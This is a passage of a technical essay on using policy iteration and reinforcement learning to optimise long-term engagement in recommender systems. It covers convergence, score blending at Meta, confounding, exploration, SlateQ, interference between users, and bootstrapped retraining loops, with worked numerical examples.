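The finite-policy argument shows that the process ends, but allows it to take very many rounds, since 1,000 states and 100 items give $100^{1000}$ policies. A more useful bound is that each round multiplies the largest gap between the current values and the optimal ones by at most γ. Bhandari and Russo (2020), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs*, derive this from the fact that one greedy improvement already brings the values that much closer. With a discount factor of 0.983, it takes 41 rounds to guarantee that the gap has halved.

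Actual progress is often much faster than the guarantee. In the example, the largest gap falls from 23.2 minutes to 6.8 in the first round, compared with a guaranteed 20.8, and to zero in the second. Van Roy applies policy iteration to a queue of up to twenty customers, where the policy determines when to pay for faster service, and the method converges after six iterations. He says that policy iteration commonly produces near-optimal policies within a few iterations in practical problems.

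*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the fast start by treating a policy improvement as a step of Newton's method for solving equations. Newton's method replaces a curved function with its tangent line at the current guess, solves the resulting linear equation, and repeats. Policy improvement similarly makes the Bellman optimality equation linear by fixing the choice that looks best in each state. The solution to that linear equation is the value of the new policy. The paper describes the gain from a single step as often impressive.

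The YouTube researchers saw this pattern in a simulation. They compared a ranker for immediate engagement with one trained by SARSA, which learns the Q-values of the policy in use and so amounts to one policy improvement, and one trained by Q-learning, which aims for the optimal policy. In comparable set-ups, the average return per session was 166.3 for the immediate ranker, 172.1 for SARSA and 172.9 for Q-learning. One improvement therefore produced 5.8 of the 6.6 points that Q-learning gained over the immediate ranker. The simulated users were simple, so the proportion may well differ for real ones.

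In the worst case, however, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states, even when each state offers at most two actions and each action has only one possible outcome. Zhong and Ye (2026) prove this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They build a problem in which successive policies correspond to successive binary numbers, so each extra digit doubles the number of rounds.

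They attribute the slowness to every state changing its action at once, when each change would be right if all the other states kept their old actions. This happens in a mild form in the fresh-and-weary example. In the first round, switching to a solid item gains 4.4 minutes for weary users and 1.4 for fresh ones, so policy iteration makes both switches. The second round undoes the switch for fresh users. Dantzig's rule instead changes only the state with the largest gain before re-evaluating the policy. It would switch only the weary users and reach the optimal policy in one round. Zhong and Ye prove that the difference between the two methods can be exponential.

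The problems on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds need discount factors that move extremely close to 1 as the number of states grows. For a fixed discount factor, earlier results limit the number of rounds to a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The exponential case therefore doesn't apply to a company with a γ of 0.983, but a limit that grows with the number of combinations of state and item is of little practical use on a large platform. The company also has to wait in each round for real users to supply the labels, which a count of computation rounds leaves out.

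### Value iteration, Q-learning and policy gradients

Value iteration, the method Howard used for Sears, improves a set of values without evaluating a complete policy. It starts from arbitrary values, often zero, and repeatedly replaces each one with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. If it starts from zero in the example, the first sweep gives 10 for fresh users and 4 for weary ones, and the second gives 15 and 12. Greedy choice on those values is already optimal, but the values take 40 sweeps to come within a minute of the right answer. Van Roy notes that each round of policy iteration needs much more computation than a sweep of value iteration, because it evaluates a whole policy. In other problems, value iteration can also be slow to find the right choice. RL Theory gives a three-state example in which it can keep preferring the wrong action for any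 chosen number of sweeps, if the two options are close enough in value.

Q-learning estimates the optimal Q-values directly. Its label is the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the best next item, whether or not the incumbent policy would show that item. Suppose the app shows bait to a fresh user, and the model predicts 44.4 for a solid item and 40 for bait once the user is weary. Q-learning's label is 10 + 0.9 × 44.4, or about 50. If the incumbent policy shows bait to everyone, a label that follows it is 10 + 0.9 × 40, or 46. Q-learning's labels already assume the better next choice, while the retraining loop improves only when engineers deploy the next policy.

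*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls a method on-policy if it evaluates and improves the same policy that generates its data, as the retraining loop does. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use data from one policy to learn about another, but it then relies more on predictions for choices that the logs may rarely contain. In the YouTube simulation, SARSA and Q-learning both had a return of 168.4 when they used the simplest way of filling the screen. After the researchers changed how simulated users chose items, without giving the algorithms this information, SARSA had a return of 166.8 and Q-learning 166.5. The gap is small, but the researchers think on-policy learning may sometimes be more robust to a wrong model of users.

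Policy gradient methods adjust the probability that a policy shows each item. Bhandari and Russo show that the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, depends on the same Q-values as policy iteration, weighted by how often users are in each state. A small step might have the app show solid items 10 per cent of the time instead of never. As the steps grow without limit, several of these methods become policy iteration. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) finds the same limit for a broad family called policy mirror descent. Both analyses assume exact calculations. Bhandari and Russo acknowledge that small steps may be essential to control errors when Q-values are estimated. A loop that always deploys the greedy choice lacks that protection.

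### Blending the old score with the Q-value

Companies seldom replace a ranking score outright, since it may reflect revenue or years of tuning. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem at Meta, where an auction selects the recommendation. The old score f is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. They keep this score and add the Q-value of the auction policy, which measures conversions over a longer period:

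$$\text{new score}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,f(s,a) + \alpha\,Q^{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

The weight α ranges from 0, which keeps the old policy, to 1, which gives an ordinary policy improvement. Xu and colleagues prove that for any weight in between, the blended policy does at least as well as the old one from every state, measured by the return in the Q-value.

Their proof looks at a state where the two policies pick different items, say $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$. The new item has at least as high a blended score as the old one, and rearranging that inequality gives:

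$$\alpha\left[Q^{\text{old}}(s,a_{\text{new}}) - Q^{\text{old}}(s,a_{\text{old}})\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\left[f(s,a_{\text{old}}) - f(s,a_{\text{new}})\right] > 0$$

The right-hand side is positive because the old policy always picked the item with the highest f, assuming no ties. An item with a lower f can get a higher blended score only if its Q-value is higher. Each single departure from the old policy is therefore an improvement, and by the earlier argument, so is using the new policy permanently. The theorem covers only long-term conversions. Wherever the choice changes, the new item has a lower f than the old one, so the platform may lose some immediate auction value.

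The proof doesn't cover a second round of the same step, in which we estimate the Q-values of the blended policy, combine them with the same f, and deploy the result. The policy to improve on is now greedy on the blend rather than on f, so its item may have a lower f than the item the next policy would choose. The right-hand side of the inequality can then be negative, so the inequality doesn't rule out the next policy choosing an item with a lower Q-value because that item has a higher f.

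The fresh-and-weary example shows that this can do real damage. Let f be the immediate minutes and let α be 0.25. The old policy is greedy on f, so it shows bait to everyone, as the theorem requires. The blended scores are:

| Round | Policy evaluated | Fresh user: bait / solid | Weary user: bait / solid | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bait to everyone | 19.00 / 16.35 | 13.00 / 13.35 | Bait if fresh, solid if weary |
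| 2 | Bait if fresh, solid if weary | 24.21 / 21.04 | 18.21 / 18.04 | Bait to everyone |

The first round improves the policy, as the theorem guarantees, and reaches the optimal one. The second round returns to showing everyone bait, and the values fall from 66.8 and 63.2 to 46 and 40. The third round repeats the first, so the system alternates forever between the best and worst of its four policies.

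The choice for weary users now switches back to bait. Under bait for everyone, one solid item raised their Q-value by 4.4 minutes, because it was their only chance to recover. Under the better policy produced by the first round, they will get a solid item next time anyway, so showing one now gains only 2.3 minutes. Multiplied by 0.25, this comes to 0.58, which is less than the 0.75 that bait gains from its extra immediate minute.

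The same loop succeeds when α is 0.9. It goes from bait to solid items for everyone, then to the optimal policy, and stays there. Xu and colleagues claim only a single improvement over the auction policy, so the cycle doesn't contradict their theorem. But it does mean that a company can't reapply the theorem after each retraining while holding the old score fixed.

One remedy is to blend each new Q-value with the previous round's complete score instead of the original f. The current policy is then greedy on the score that enters the blend, so the proof holds again. But the weight on f shrinks each round. With α at 0.25, it falls below 6 per cent after ten rounds, which a company that depends on auction revenue may not accept. Alternatively, the company can add f to the reward, so that the Q-values include auction value in later periods as well as the current one. Greedy choice on those Q-values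 is ordinary policy iteration, and each round improves the combined return, although long-term conversions on their own may fall.

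## What the prediction must get right: user state, causation and coverage

The guarantee that retraining never lowers the return assumes exact Q-values for every state and item. Engineers estimate those values from logs, and the estimates can be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind won't fix. The system may record too little about its users. The logged outcomes may depend more on which users saw an item than on the item's effect, and some items may not appear in the logs at all. Lists of items, interactions between users and very small effects also make estimation harder.

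### What the system must know about the user

A state has to contain everything from the user's past that helps to predict the future. Put exactly, anyone who knows the current state and the displayed item should gain nothing from also knowing the earlier history:

$$P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \text{history}) = P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Theorists call this the Markov property. The fresh-and-weary app loses it if it keeps no record of weariness. Ana is fresh and Ben is weary, but their records look the same, so the model must make the same predictions for both. Suppose the incumbent policy shows solid items to everyone, and the engineers try bait on a random sample of users, nine-tenths of them fresh and the rest newly arrived and weary. For fresh users, bait has a Q-value of 61.3 and a solid item 60. For weary users, the values are 55.3 and 57. The model learns the averages, which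 are 60.7 for bait and 59.7 for a solid item. The new policy therefore shows bait to both Ana and Ben, although a solid item would be better for Ben.

Bait then makes everyone weary, and listening falls from 6 minutes a period to 4. By the next round almost every user in the logs is weary, a solid item gains them 4.4 minutes, and the policy switches back. Users recover, bait looks better again, and the app alternates between the two policies forever. The averages describe the mixture of users that the old policy produced, and each new policy changes that mixture. If the app had recorded weariness, the same rounds would have led to 6.5 minutes of listening a period.

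The obvious remedy is to include more history in the user state. In this example, recording whether the last item was bait would identify weary users exactly. For real systems, the YouTube researchers recommend reusing the features of the existing short-term ranker, which after years of engineering usually capture almost everything that predicts an immediate response. They add that these features often predict their own future values well too, and that engineers can often check this by inspection. That check relies on judgement, though. Two users may respond identically today even though one has a subscription that ends next week, and a ranker built to predict clicks would not need the renewal date as a feature.

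Using a user's complete history as the state satisfies the Markov property automatically, but then hardly any two users share a state, so the model can't learn about one user from another. Every practical state therefore leaves out some information. Spotify's state summarises how often and how recently a user has listened to a show, but omits how they discovered it. Maystre and colleagues tested the effect of this omission. They trained their forecasts on people who had discovered shows anywhere in the app, including through search, and found that the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated for people who discovered them through the home banner.

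How much does an incomplete state cost? A general bound, which Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues quote in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, is not reassuring. If the summary gets the probabilities of the next state wrong by up to ε, the loss in value can be as large as

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one period. With a γ of 0.983, this exceeds the largest return that any user could generate unless ε is below about 0.00014. Real losses may be far smaller, but the theory doesn't promise it.

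Mladenov and colleagues also note that a randomised policy may do better than a deterministic one when the state is unreliable. For example, in the app that can't detect weariness, showing bait at random one time in six would bring 6.08 minutes a period, slightly more than showing only solid items. A loop that always deploys the greedy choice can't find that policy.

### What showing an item does

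The prediction has to give the label that would follow if the app showed the item to this user. Logs contain the labels that did follow for the users who saw it, and these can be very different people. The condition is usually written with Judea Pearl's "do" notation, in which do(a) means that someone sets the action to a regardless of what would otherwise have determined it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{label} \mid s, a\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{label} \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)\right]$$

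In an invented case, half of an app's users are heavy listeners, with about 3,000 minutes over 60 days, and half are light listeners, with about 600. A true-crime banner adds 20 minutes to anyone's total and a comedy banner adds 60. The incumbent policy shows true crime to 90 per cent of heavy listeners and 10 per cent of light ones, and comedy to the rest. The average 60-day totals are:

| Banner | Heavy listeners | Light listeners | Everyone who saw it in the logs | Everyone who saw it at random |
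|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True crime | 3,020 | 620 | 2,780 | 1,820 |
| Comedy | 3,060 | 660 | 900 | 1,860 |

A model whose inputs don't identify the heavy listeners will learn the third column of figures. It will predict 1,880 more minutes for true crime than for comedy, although comedy is better for every user. The greedy policy then shows true crime to everyone, and the average total falls from 1,840 minutes to 1,820. Gathering more logs of the same kind makes the wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

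Listening level is a confounder here, meaning it affects both which item the user sees and the outcome. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary engineering introduces confounding, even though the recommender's own software chose the items and every input to that choice is on record. In an example from the advertising company Criteo, a recommender uses one feature of the user on day 1. On day 2 the engineers add a second, which improves results. They then decide that it isn't worth the extra complexity and go back to the first feature alone, training on the day 2 logs. Because the second feature determined what users saw on day 2, the new model is confounded, and in a simulation the click rate drops on day 3. It recovers on day 4, because the day 3 logs no longer depend on the missing feature.

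With a 60-day label, that recovery would take at least two months. An A/B test can make the problem last as long as the test does. If only one group's recommender uses the second feature and both groups' recommenders learn from a shared log, the one without the feature stays confounded throughout the test and looks worse than it is. Merkov and colleagues suggest training each recommender on its own log, which removes the bias but leaves each with less data. They find the same problem when separate teams build models with different features, say one for clicks and one for sales. Many feeds combine predictions in this way.

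Choosing the banner at random removes the confounding. Heavy listeners are then as likely as light listeners to get each genre, and the averages come out at 1,820 and 1,860, as in the last column. The two genres don't need to have equal probabilities. Maystre and colleagues assume only that, given the recorded state, the incumbent's choice depends on nothing but independent chance. The difference between the labels of two items in the same state is then the causal effect of showing one instead of the other.

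A related method reweights uneven logs. It weights each recommendation by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that the policy would make it. A heavy listener had a 10 per cent chance of seeing comedy, so each one who did counts ten times. In the example this gives 1,860 for comedy, the correct figure. The method works if the system stored the true probabilities when it made the choices. *PUID* (2026) warns that if engineers estimate them afterwards, the estimates go wrong whenever a confounder is missing from the records. Even with correct probabilities, a few very heavily weighted users can make the result erratic.

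A subtler causal error is to credit a recommendation with listening that would have happened anyway. This matters most when the label counts only listening to the displayed show. A user who hears a daily news podcast every morning has a high label for that podcast with or without a banner. Spotify's method therefore subtracts the listening expected without the recommendation. The subtraction hardly matters for shows that are new to the user. When Spotify withheld the promotions it had chosen for a group of users, they were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as users who saw the promotion. The subtraction does matter a lot for familiar shows. Maystre and colleagues found that people are most likely to listen to whatever they have played recently, but that a recommendation often changes their listening more when recent engagement is low. Their evidence on familiar shows comes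 only from logs, with no experiment to confirm it.

### Items and states missing from the logs

Reweighting and a better state don't help with an item that the policy never shows. To improve on a policy in some state, the engineers need the Q-value of every item in that state, so every item needs some chance of appearing in every state. Maystre and colleagues explicitly assume this. In the true-crime example, one round of bad retraining removes comedy from the logs, so the next round has no data that could reveal the mistake.

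A model can extrapolate to such items, but overestimates get corrected more readily than underestimates. If the prediction is too high, the app shows the item, collects labels that are lower than predicted, and lowers the prediction in the next round. The app never shows an item it has underestimated, so that error can persist for as long as the loop runs.

ε-greedy, a simple form of exploration, shows a random item with probability ε and otherwise shows the item with the highest prediction. With A items to choose from, each has a chance of at least ε/A of being shown in every state. If ε is 1 per cent and there are 100 candidates, that chance is one in 10,000. An app that makes 100 million recommendations a day, one per user, would try each item on about 10,000 random users daily. That is plenty for a rough average over the whole population, but only about ten of those users would belong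 to a type that makes up one in a thousand.

Random exploration gives much less data on states that the app reaches only through several unusual choices in a row. Suppose the first two lessons of a language course hold listeners for less time than a comedy would, but the third tends to start a lasting habit. The incumbent policy always shows comedies. Random exploration shows a given user lessons one and two on consecutive days with probability $(1/10{,}000)^2$, or one in 100 million, so in an app with 100 million users, about one user a day gets that far. The probability of all three lessons in a row is one in a trillion, so that happens about once in 27 years.

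Exact policy iteration would learn to recommend the whole course. The first round would learn to give the third lesson to anyone who has had two. The second round would extend this to people who have had one lesson, and the next to beginners. Because the loop learns the course backwards, its first step depends on data from users who have had two lessons, a state that random exploration almost never reaches. Until the loop learns to follow lesson one with lesson two, lesson one looks like a mistake, because the incumbent policy follows it with a comedy.

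Some users will find the lessons on their own, so the logs will contain more examples than chance would produce. But people who seek out a language course probably differ from people who would be shown one on a banner, which brings back the confounding problem. Xu and colleagues observe that logged data rarely covers enough choices to find a near-optimal policy, so at Meta they looked for a single improvement that stays close to the existing policy. This is prudent, but it also keeps the new policy from recommending the language course.

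### Splitting the value of a list

Most apps show several items at once, and then the choice to evaluate is the whole list. Ten items in order from 1,000 candidates make about $10^{30}$ possible lists, far too many to try even once. SlateQ, the method that *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* introduces, splits the value of a list into values for single items. It needs two assumptions:

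- The user picks exactly one item from the list, or none.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on what the user picked, and the other items on the list have no further effect.

Write $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ for the return to expect once a user in state s has picked item i, with "nothing" counted as one of the items. By the first assumption, exactly one of these outcomes happens. By the second, $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the same whichever list i came from. The value of a list L is therefore an average, weighted by the chance of each pick:

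$$Q(s,L) = \sum_{i \in L} P(i \mid s, L)\,\bar{Q}(s,i)$$

If Ana has a 30 per cent chance of picking a comedy worth 100 minutes, a 20 per cent chance of picking a series worth 135 minutes, and a 50 per cent chance of picking nothing and listening for 60 minutes later in the week, the list is worth an expected 30 + 27 + 30 = 87 minutes.

With SlateQ, the model has to learn one value per item in each state instead of one per list. In a simulation small enough to allow both approaches, SlateQ gave a return of 170.7 per session, compared with 164.2 for learning a separate value for each of 1,140 lists and 160.6 for random lists. SlateQ also took about a sixth of the training time of the list-by-list method, although that method would reach the optimal policy with enough exploration.

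Even when a list's value is split into values for each item, sorting the items may not produce the best list, because they compete for the user's attention. The YouTube researchers give an example with room for two items. Item A has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8. Two other items each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1, while picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The chance of each pick is its share of the total appeal. Sorting by appeal times value puts A first, and a list with A and one of the others is worth 2.6/4, or 0.65. The two others without A are worth 2/3, because A takes picks away from items worth more. An exact method for finding the best list runs reasonably fast, but many systems sort anyway, including the one in YouTube's live test.

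Lists also make coverage harder, because the logs contain data on an item's $\bar{Q}$ only when a user picks that item. Showing an unappealing item beside nine attractive ones may produce no such data.

The assumption of a single pick is quite accurate in some settings. On YouTube, people watch one video at a time, and the YouTube researchers treat a return to the list for another video as a separate choice in a new state. The assumption that the other items have no effect is more doubtful. The researchers accept that an item the user passes over may still arouse curiosity that affects later choices, perhaps through its thumbnail alone. Someone who closes the app after scrolling past five alarming headlines may be less inclined to come back than someone who scrolled past five recipes, but SlateQ gives both lists the same value when the user picks nothing. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes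 a shopping recommender at ByteDance, argues that an item's usefulness depends on its neighbours and position. Its designers therefore train a model to score complete lists. They use this model only during training, so it can be much larger than one that has to respond while a user waits.

The simulation gives some evidence that SlateQ can tolerate errors in its choice probabilities. When simulated users scanned the list from the top instead of weighing all the items together, SlateQ still beat the ranker for immediate engagement, by 166.8 to 163.6. Both of SlateQ's main assumptions still held in this test, so it doesn't show what happens when the items users pass over matter.

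Spotify makes a similar simplification across shows. It assumes that if the app doesn't recommend a show today, later listening to that show doesn't depend on which show it recommended instead. Maystre and colleagues say this is probably false, because a successful recommendation can replace other listening and a poor one can drive the user away. They are partly reassured by their A/B tests, in which total podcast listening rose, so the new listening can't all have come at the expense of other shows.

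### Users and creators who affect one another

The argument for policy iteration follows one user at a time. Xu and colleagues state the assumption this requires, that each user's circumstances and interests evolve independently of other users'. This can hardly be right on a social platform. If the app shows Ana's post to Ben, Ben may comment, and the comment may bring Ana back tomorrow. Her return is a result of the recommendation made to Ben, but it appears only in Ana's labels, so the model will credit it to whatever the app showed Ana.

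Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because a randomised test on a few users measures an item's effect while everyone else stays under the old policy. Suppose 100 guests will each book one room on a travel site, whatever it promotes. The site promotes half of its rooms, which get 60 bookings while the rest get 40, so promotion appears to raise bookings by 50 per cent. If the site then promotes every room, it still gets 100 bookings. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026), a paper on experiments in such marketplaces, says this kind of competition can bias simple estimates by a factor of two or more.

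The bias can also make an effect look too small. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform whose recommender trains on feedback from all users. When treated users behave differently, their feedback changes the shared training data and so alters what the control group sees, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. The experiment treated only 10 per cent of users to limit this, but the paper still presents its results as lower bounds.

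One way to reduce the bias in marketplace experiments is to randomise buyers and sellers at the same time, which gives the analyst more comparisons. Some bias remains. For small effects, *The Double Diagonal Estimator* proves that an earlier estimate from such designs is too high and that its own is too low.

Even a perfect experiment on users would miss how creators respond to a new policy. If the policy favours three-minute videos, creators will start cutting their videos to that length, and the stock of items will change. Exploration on 1 per cent of traffic gives them little reason to do so, so the logs from before the launch don't show this response. The data for the next retraining round will include it, but by then the new policy is already in use.

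### Effects too small to detect

Even if every condition so far holds, a single recommendation barely changes a 60-day outcome. In the true-crime example, comedy is 40 minutes better, but the difference between heavy and light listeners alone gives the totals a standard deviation of 1,200 minutes. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the app needs 7,200 random users for each genre. If the gap were 4 minutes, it would need 720,000. A model that accounts for how much each user normally listens can remove some of the variation, but much would remain. The app also needs such comparisons for thousands of items and many kinds of user. Spotify reduced the data needed by making strong assumptions about how listening habits form, by a factor of up to 120,000 in its own illustration.

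Mladenov and colleagues study how small effects combine with an unreliable state. In their model, an app recommends either "Choc", which is tempting but lowers the user's satisfaction, or "Kale", which is less tempting but raises it. If satisfaction is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, Choc brings 8s units of engagement on average and Kale 2s. At a satisfaction of 0.5, Choc therefore brings 4 units and Kale 1. But recommending only Choc eventually lowers satisfaction to about 0.08, where each recommendation brings 0.6 units, whereas recommending only Kale raises it to 0.92, where each brings 1.8.

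The best policy recommends Kale to dissatisfied users and Choc to satisfied ones. But one recommendation changes satisfaction only slightly, so the two Q-values are close at every level of satisfaction. When the researchers added noise to the app's measurement of satisfaction, the estimated Q-values became practically indistinguishable except for the most satisfied users, and the resulting policies were very poor.

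The gap between the best and second-best Q-values is called the advantage. If each estimate may be wrong by up to δ, an advantage smaller than 2δ can disappear or change sign. A policy that makes this mistake in every period can lose up to about 2δ/(1 − γ) in total.

Their remedy, advantage amplification, is to make each choice last longer. If the app must repeat its choice for k periods, the wrong choice does its harm k times, and the advantage grows by a factor of roughly

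$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}$$

For five periods and a γ of 0.95, the factor is about 4.5. An advantage of 1, which errors of 1 in each estimate could easily hide, grows to 4.5, which is too large for those errors to hide. This works if the user's state changes slowly, so that the right choice now is probably still right four periods later. Mladenov and colleagues measure this by L, the most that an action's optimal Q-value can change from one period to the next. Being unable to switch reduces engagement over the user's whole future by at most 2kL/(1 − γ), which is 2 units when L is 0.01. The guaranteed growth in the advantage is also smaller when L is larger, and disappears if the state changes too fast.

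In simulations with noisy measurements, repeating actions nearly doubled the return when γ was 0.99. A gentler version, which gives the policy an artificial penalty for each switch, lets it react to sudden events but gave smaller gains. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that part of the larger gain came from better training data, because the exploring policy also repeated its random actions. The language course shows how repetition could improve the data. If the app can choose "the next lesson" as an action and must stick with it for three days, random exploration has a one in 10,000 chance of completing the course, instead of one in a trillion.

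A real app could commit to one kind of recommendation for a week, such as unfamiliar shows, though it wouldn't show the same banner all week. Someone would have to decide which kinds to offer. One simulation had only two kinds of item, and the other had only five target levels of "kaleness".

### Whether public datasets contain long-term effects

Researchers outside the large companies often test long-horizon methods on public datasets of film ratings. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, examined whether those datasets contain any long-term effects. For each of four datasets (EachMovie, two versions of MovieLens, and Netflix), they trained a neural network to predict ratings and used it as a simulated user that rated 40 recommendations in a row.

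One study compared five reinforcement learning methods with a model that recommended the film with the highest predicted rating. The simpler model had the highest average rating on three of the datasets. On the smaller MovieLens set it scored 4.680, just behind the best reinforcement learner's 4.689. Giving the reinforcement learners a higher discount factor, which puts more weight on later ratings, generally made them worse.

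Lee and colleagues then searched directly for better sequences using beam search, which keeps the ten best partial sequences at each step and extends them. Choosing greedily achieved between 98.4 and 99.8 per cent of the rating that beam search found. Ten sequences are a tiny sample of the possibilities, so the search could have missed a much better one, but this result and the other two together make large long-term effects in the simulations unlikely.

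That is roughly what one should expect from the data, since a rating records how someone felt about a film and the datasets don't record whether the person came back the following month. If today's choice has no effect on later rewards, the item with the best immediate reward also has the highest Q-value, and policy iteration can't improve on choosing it. Results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence about long-term recommendation in either direction, and researchers need logs or experiments that follow people for longer.

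## What the retraining loop must get right: fresh data, delay and error

In policy improvement, an item's value depends on what follows it under the current policy. If older policies produced some of the logs, a model can fit those logs perfectly and still give misleading estimates for the next round.

### Logs from several policies

Engineers have a good reason to keep old logs, since more data makes estimates less noisy. But a model trained on logs from several policies estimates a weighted average of their Q-values:

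$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s,a)\,Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Here $w_i(s,a)$ is the share of the logged examples of item a in state s that come from policy $\pi_i$. Each policy's logs contain mostly the items it ranks highest, so the weights differ from item to item.

Take the fresh-and-weary app again, in which bait holds people's attention but tires them and a solid item lets them recover. Suppose it has completed one round with bait for everyone and one with solid items for everyone. In each round it gave a tenth of fresh users the other item once, then returned to its usual policy. With equal numbers of fresh users in the two rounds, the labels average out as follows:

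| Item shown to a fresh user | Label in the bait round | Label in the solid round | Pooled average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bait | 46 (90% of examples) | 61.3 (10%) | 47.5 |
| Solid | 47.4 (10% of examples) | 60 (90%) | 58.7 |

The incumbent policy shows solid items to everyone, and under that policy bait is better for a fresh user by 1.3 minutes. In the pooled data the solid item looks better by 11.2 minutes, because its average includes the benefit of the better recommendations that followed it in its own round. The app therefore keeps showing solid items to everyone instead of moving to the optimal policy, which shows bait to fresh users and solid items to weary ones. If the engineers delete nothing, they need logs from 96 rounds of the solid policy, or 16 years at six rounds a year, before bait's average overtakes the solid item's.

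The simplest remedy is to discard logs from earlier policies. Another is to add the policy version as a model input and set it to the current version when predicting. Both leave less data for each estimate, which is a serious problem when effects are small. Maystre and colleagues pooled discoveries over a fairly long period because learning what makes each show habit-forming takes many listeners. Their forecasts were well calibrated, so the mixture of policies probably did little harm.

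### Retraining every 12 hours on two-week outcomes

A company can also retrain so often that no single policy lasts for the whole period a label covers. Suppose it counts outcomes over two weeks and deploys a new model to everyone every 12 hours. By the time a label is complete, 28 successive models have chosen what the user saw. The label measures the value of showing an item and then following those 28 policies in turn, which is not strictly the Q-value of any one of them. It is close to the latest policy's Q-value if the policies barely differ, but if they swing back and forth, it may describe a mixture that resembles none of them.

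Meta's auction system has this timetable, but Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by training on interactions with the old auction policy. They retrained every 12 hours on conversions over 14 days. During the six-week test, the new policy served only 2 per cent of roughly 2 billion daily users. Six weeks of retraining produces 84 models, but they all estimate the Q-values of the old policy, so the result is one policy improvement with up-to-date data.

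If Meta had moved everyone to the new policy and trained on the results, the closest theory would be the "optimistic" policy iteration described in *Approximate Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2010). This method updates the value estimates a limited number of times towards those of the new policy, then moves on to the next policy. With one update per policy it becomes value iteration, and with very many it becomes ordinary policy iteration. A moderate number of updates is most efficient in practice. But convergence is more fragile. When updates reach different states at irregular times, as they would with live traffic, the standard guarantee holds only if the starting estimates are so low that an update wouldn't reduce any of them.

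### Six rounds a year

Waiting for complete labels keeps the policies distinct but slows the loop. With a 60-day label, a company can complete about six rounds a year if it logs recommendations for only a day or so before waiting. If it logs for a whole month, as in the March example, each round takes 90 days, so it can complete four a year.

Guaranteed progress is very slow at this pace. With a γ of 0.983, six rounds are guaranteed to remove only about 10 per cent of the starting gap from the optimal policy, and a guarantee of halving the gap takes 41 rounds, or almost seven years. Real progress is usually faster, but the catalogue and the audience also change between rounds, so a policy may be out of date before the next round improves it.

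Splitting the prediction in two can shorten the wait for part of it. Spotify's score for an unfamiliar show multiplies the probability that the user tries it by one plus the number of later days they are expected to return to it. The first factor needs only recent data, so engineers can refresh it daily. Maystre and colleagues estimated the second from people who had discovered the show more than 60 days earlier, so it still reflects how people behaved under policies from at least two months ago.

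### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces most of the wait with a prediction. The label consists of the reward so far plus the model's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{label} = r_t + \gamma^{\tau}\,\hat{Q}(s_{t+\tau},a_{t+\tau})$$

Here τ is the number of days until the user's next recommendation. Suppose Ana listens to a history series for 15 minutes on Monday, and on Tuesday the model predicts a return of 1,000 minutes from her new state and that day's recommendation. With a γ of 0.983, Monday's label is 15 + 0.983 × 1,000 = 998 minutes, and it is ready on Tuesday instead of two months later.

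Xu and colleagues use this kind of label, which needs only two successive interactions per user. Storing everyone's full history would be impossible at Meta's scale. The system keeps 15 days of history, and if a user doesn't come back within that time, the label is just the immediate reward.

Bootstrapping also makes old logs more useful. If the state is complete, a user's response to an item doesn't depend on which policy chose it. Engineers can therefore keep the response from an old log and, when computing the label, replace the logged next item with the one the current policy would show. Plain SARSA, the method used at Meta, keeps the logged next item, so it needs data from the policy it evaluates.

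The main drawback is that the model's errors enter its training labels. Suppose every fit overestimates by one minute. Tuesday's extra minute goes into Monday's label, Monday's fit adds another minute, and repeated fitting eventually pushes the estimates up by 1/(1 − γ), or 59 minutes at a γ of 0.983. An equal error for every item wouldn't change the ranking. But if the model overestimates only the states that follow, say, comedies, the accumulated error will favour comedies.

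Gaps in the user's record also do more damage when labels are bootstrapped. Suppose the fresh-and-weary app keeps no record of weariness and shows bait to everyone, so that almost all users are weary. One solid item raises a weary user's discounted total from 40 minutes to 44.4, and a label based on a long enough period of actual listening will include that gain. A bootstrapped label adds the immediate minutes, 4 for bait and 3 for a solid item, to a prediction for the next state. Both next states look identical in the records, so they get the same prediction, and bait scores one minute higher. The model therefore ranks items by immediate minutes, even though its designers gave it a long horizon.

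Bootstrapping also can't show how people will behave in states that the new policy hasn't yet produced. A week after an app starts promoting language courses, nobody has yet spent 40 days on a course that the new policy recommended. Predictions for day 40 rely on people who got there under an older policy, perhaps after searching for the course themselves.

A compromise is to use a week of actual outcomes and then a prediction for the time after that. In the one-minute example, this reduces the accumulated error from 59 minutes to about 9, but the system must wait a week for the outcomes. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) finds a similar benefit in theory for cases where the policy eventually settles. As the method moves from one-step predictions to full evaluation of each policy, the factor that multiplies the error falls from γ/(1 − γ)² to γ/(1 − γ), or from 2,450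 to 49 when γ is 0.98.

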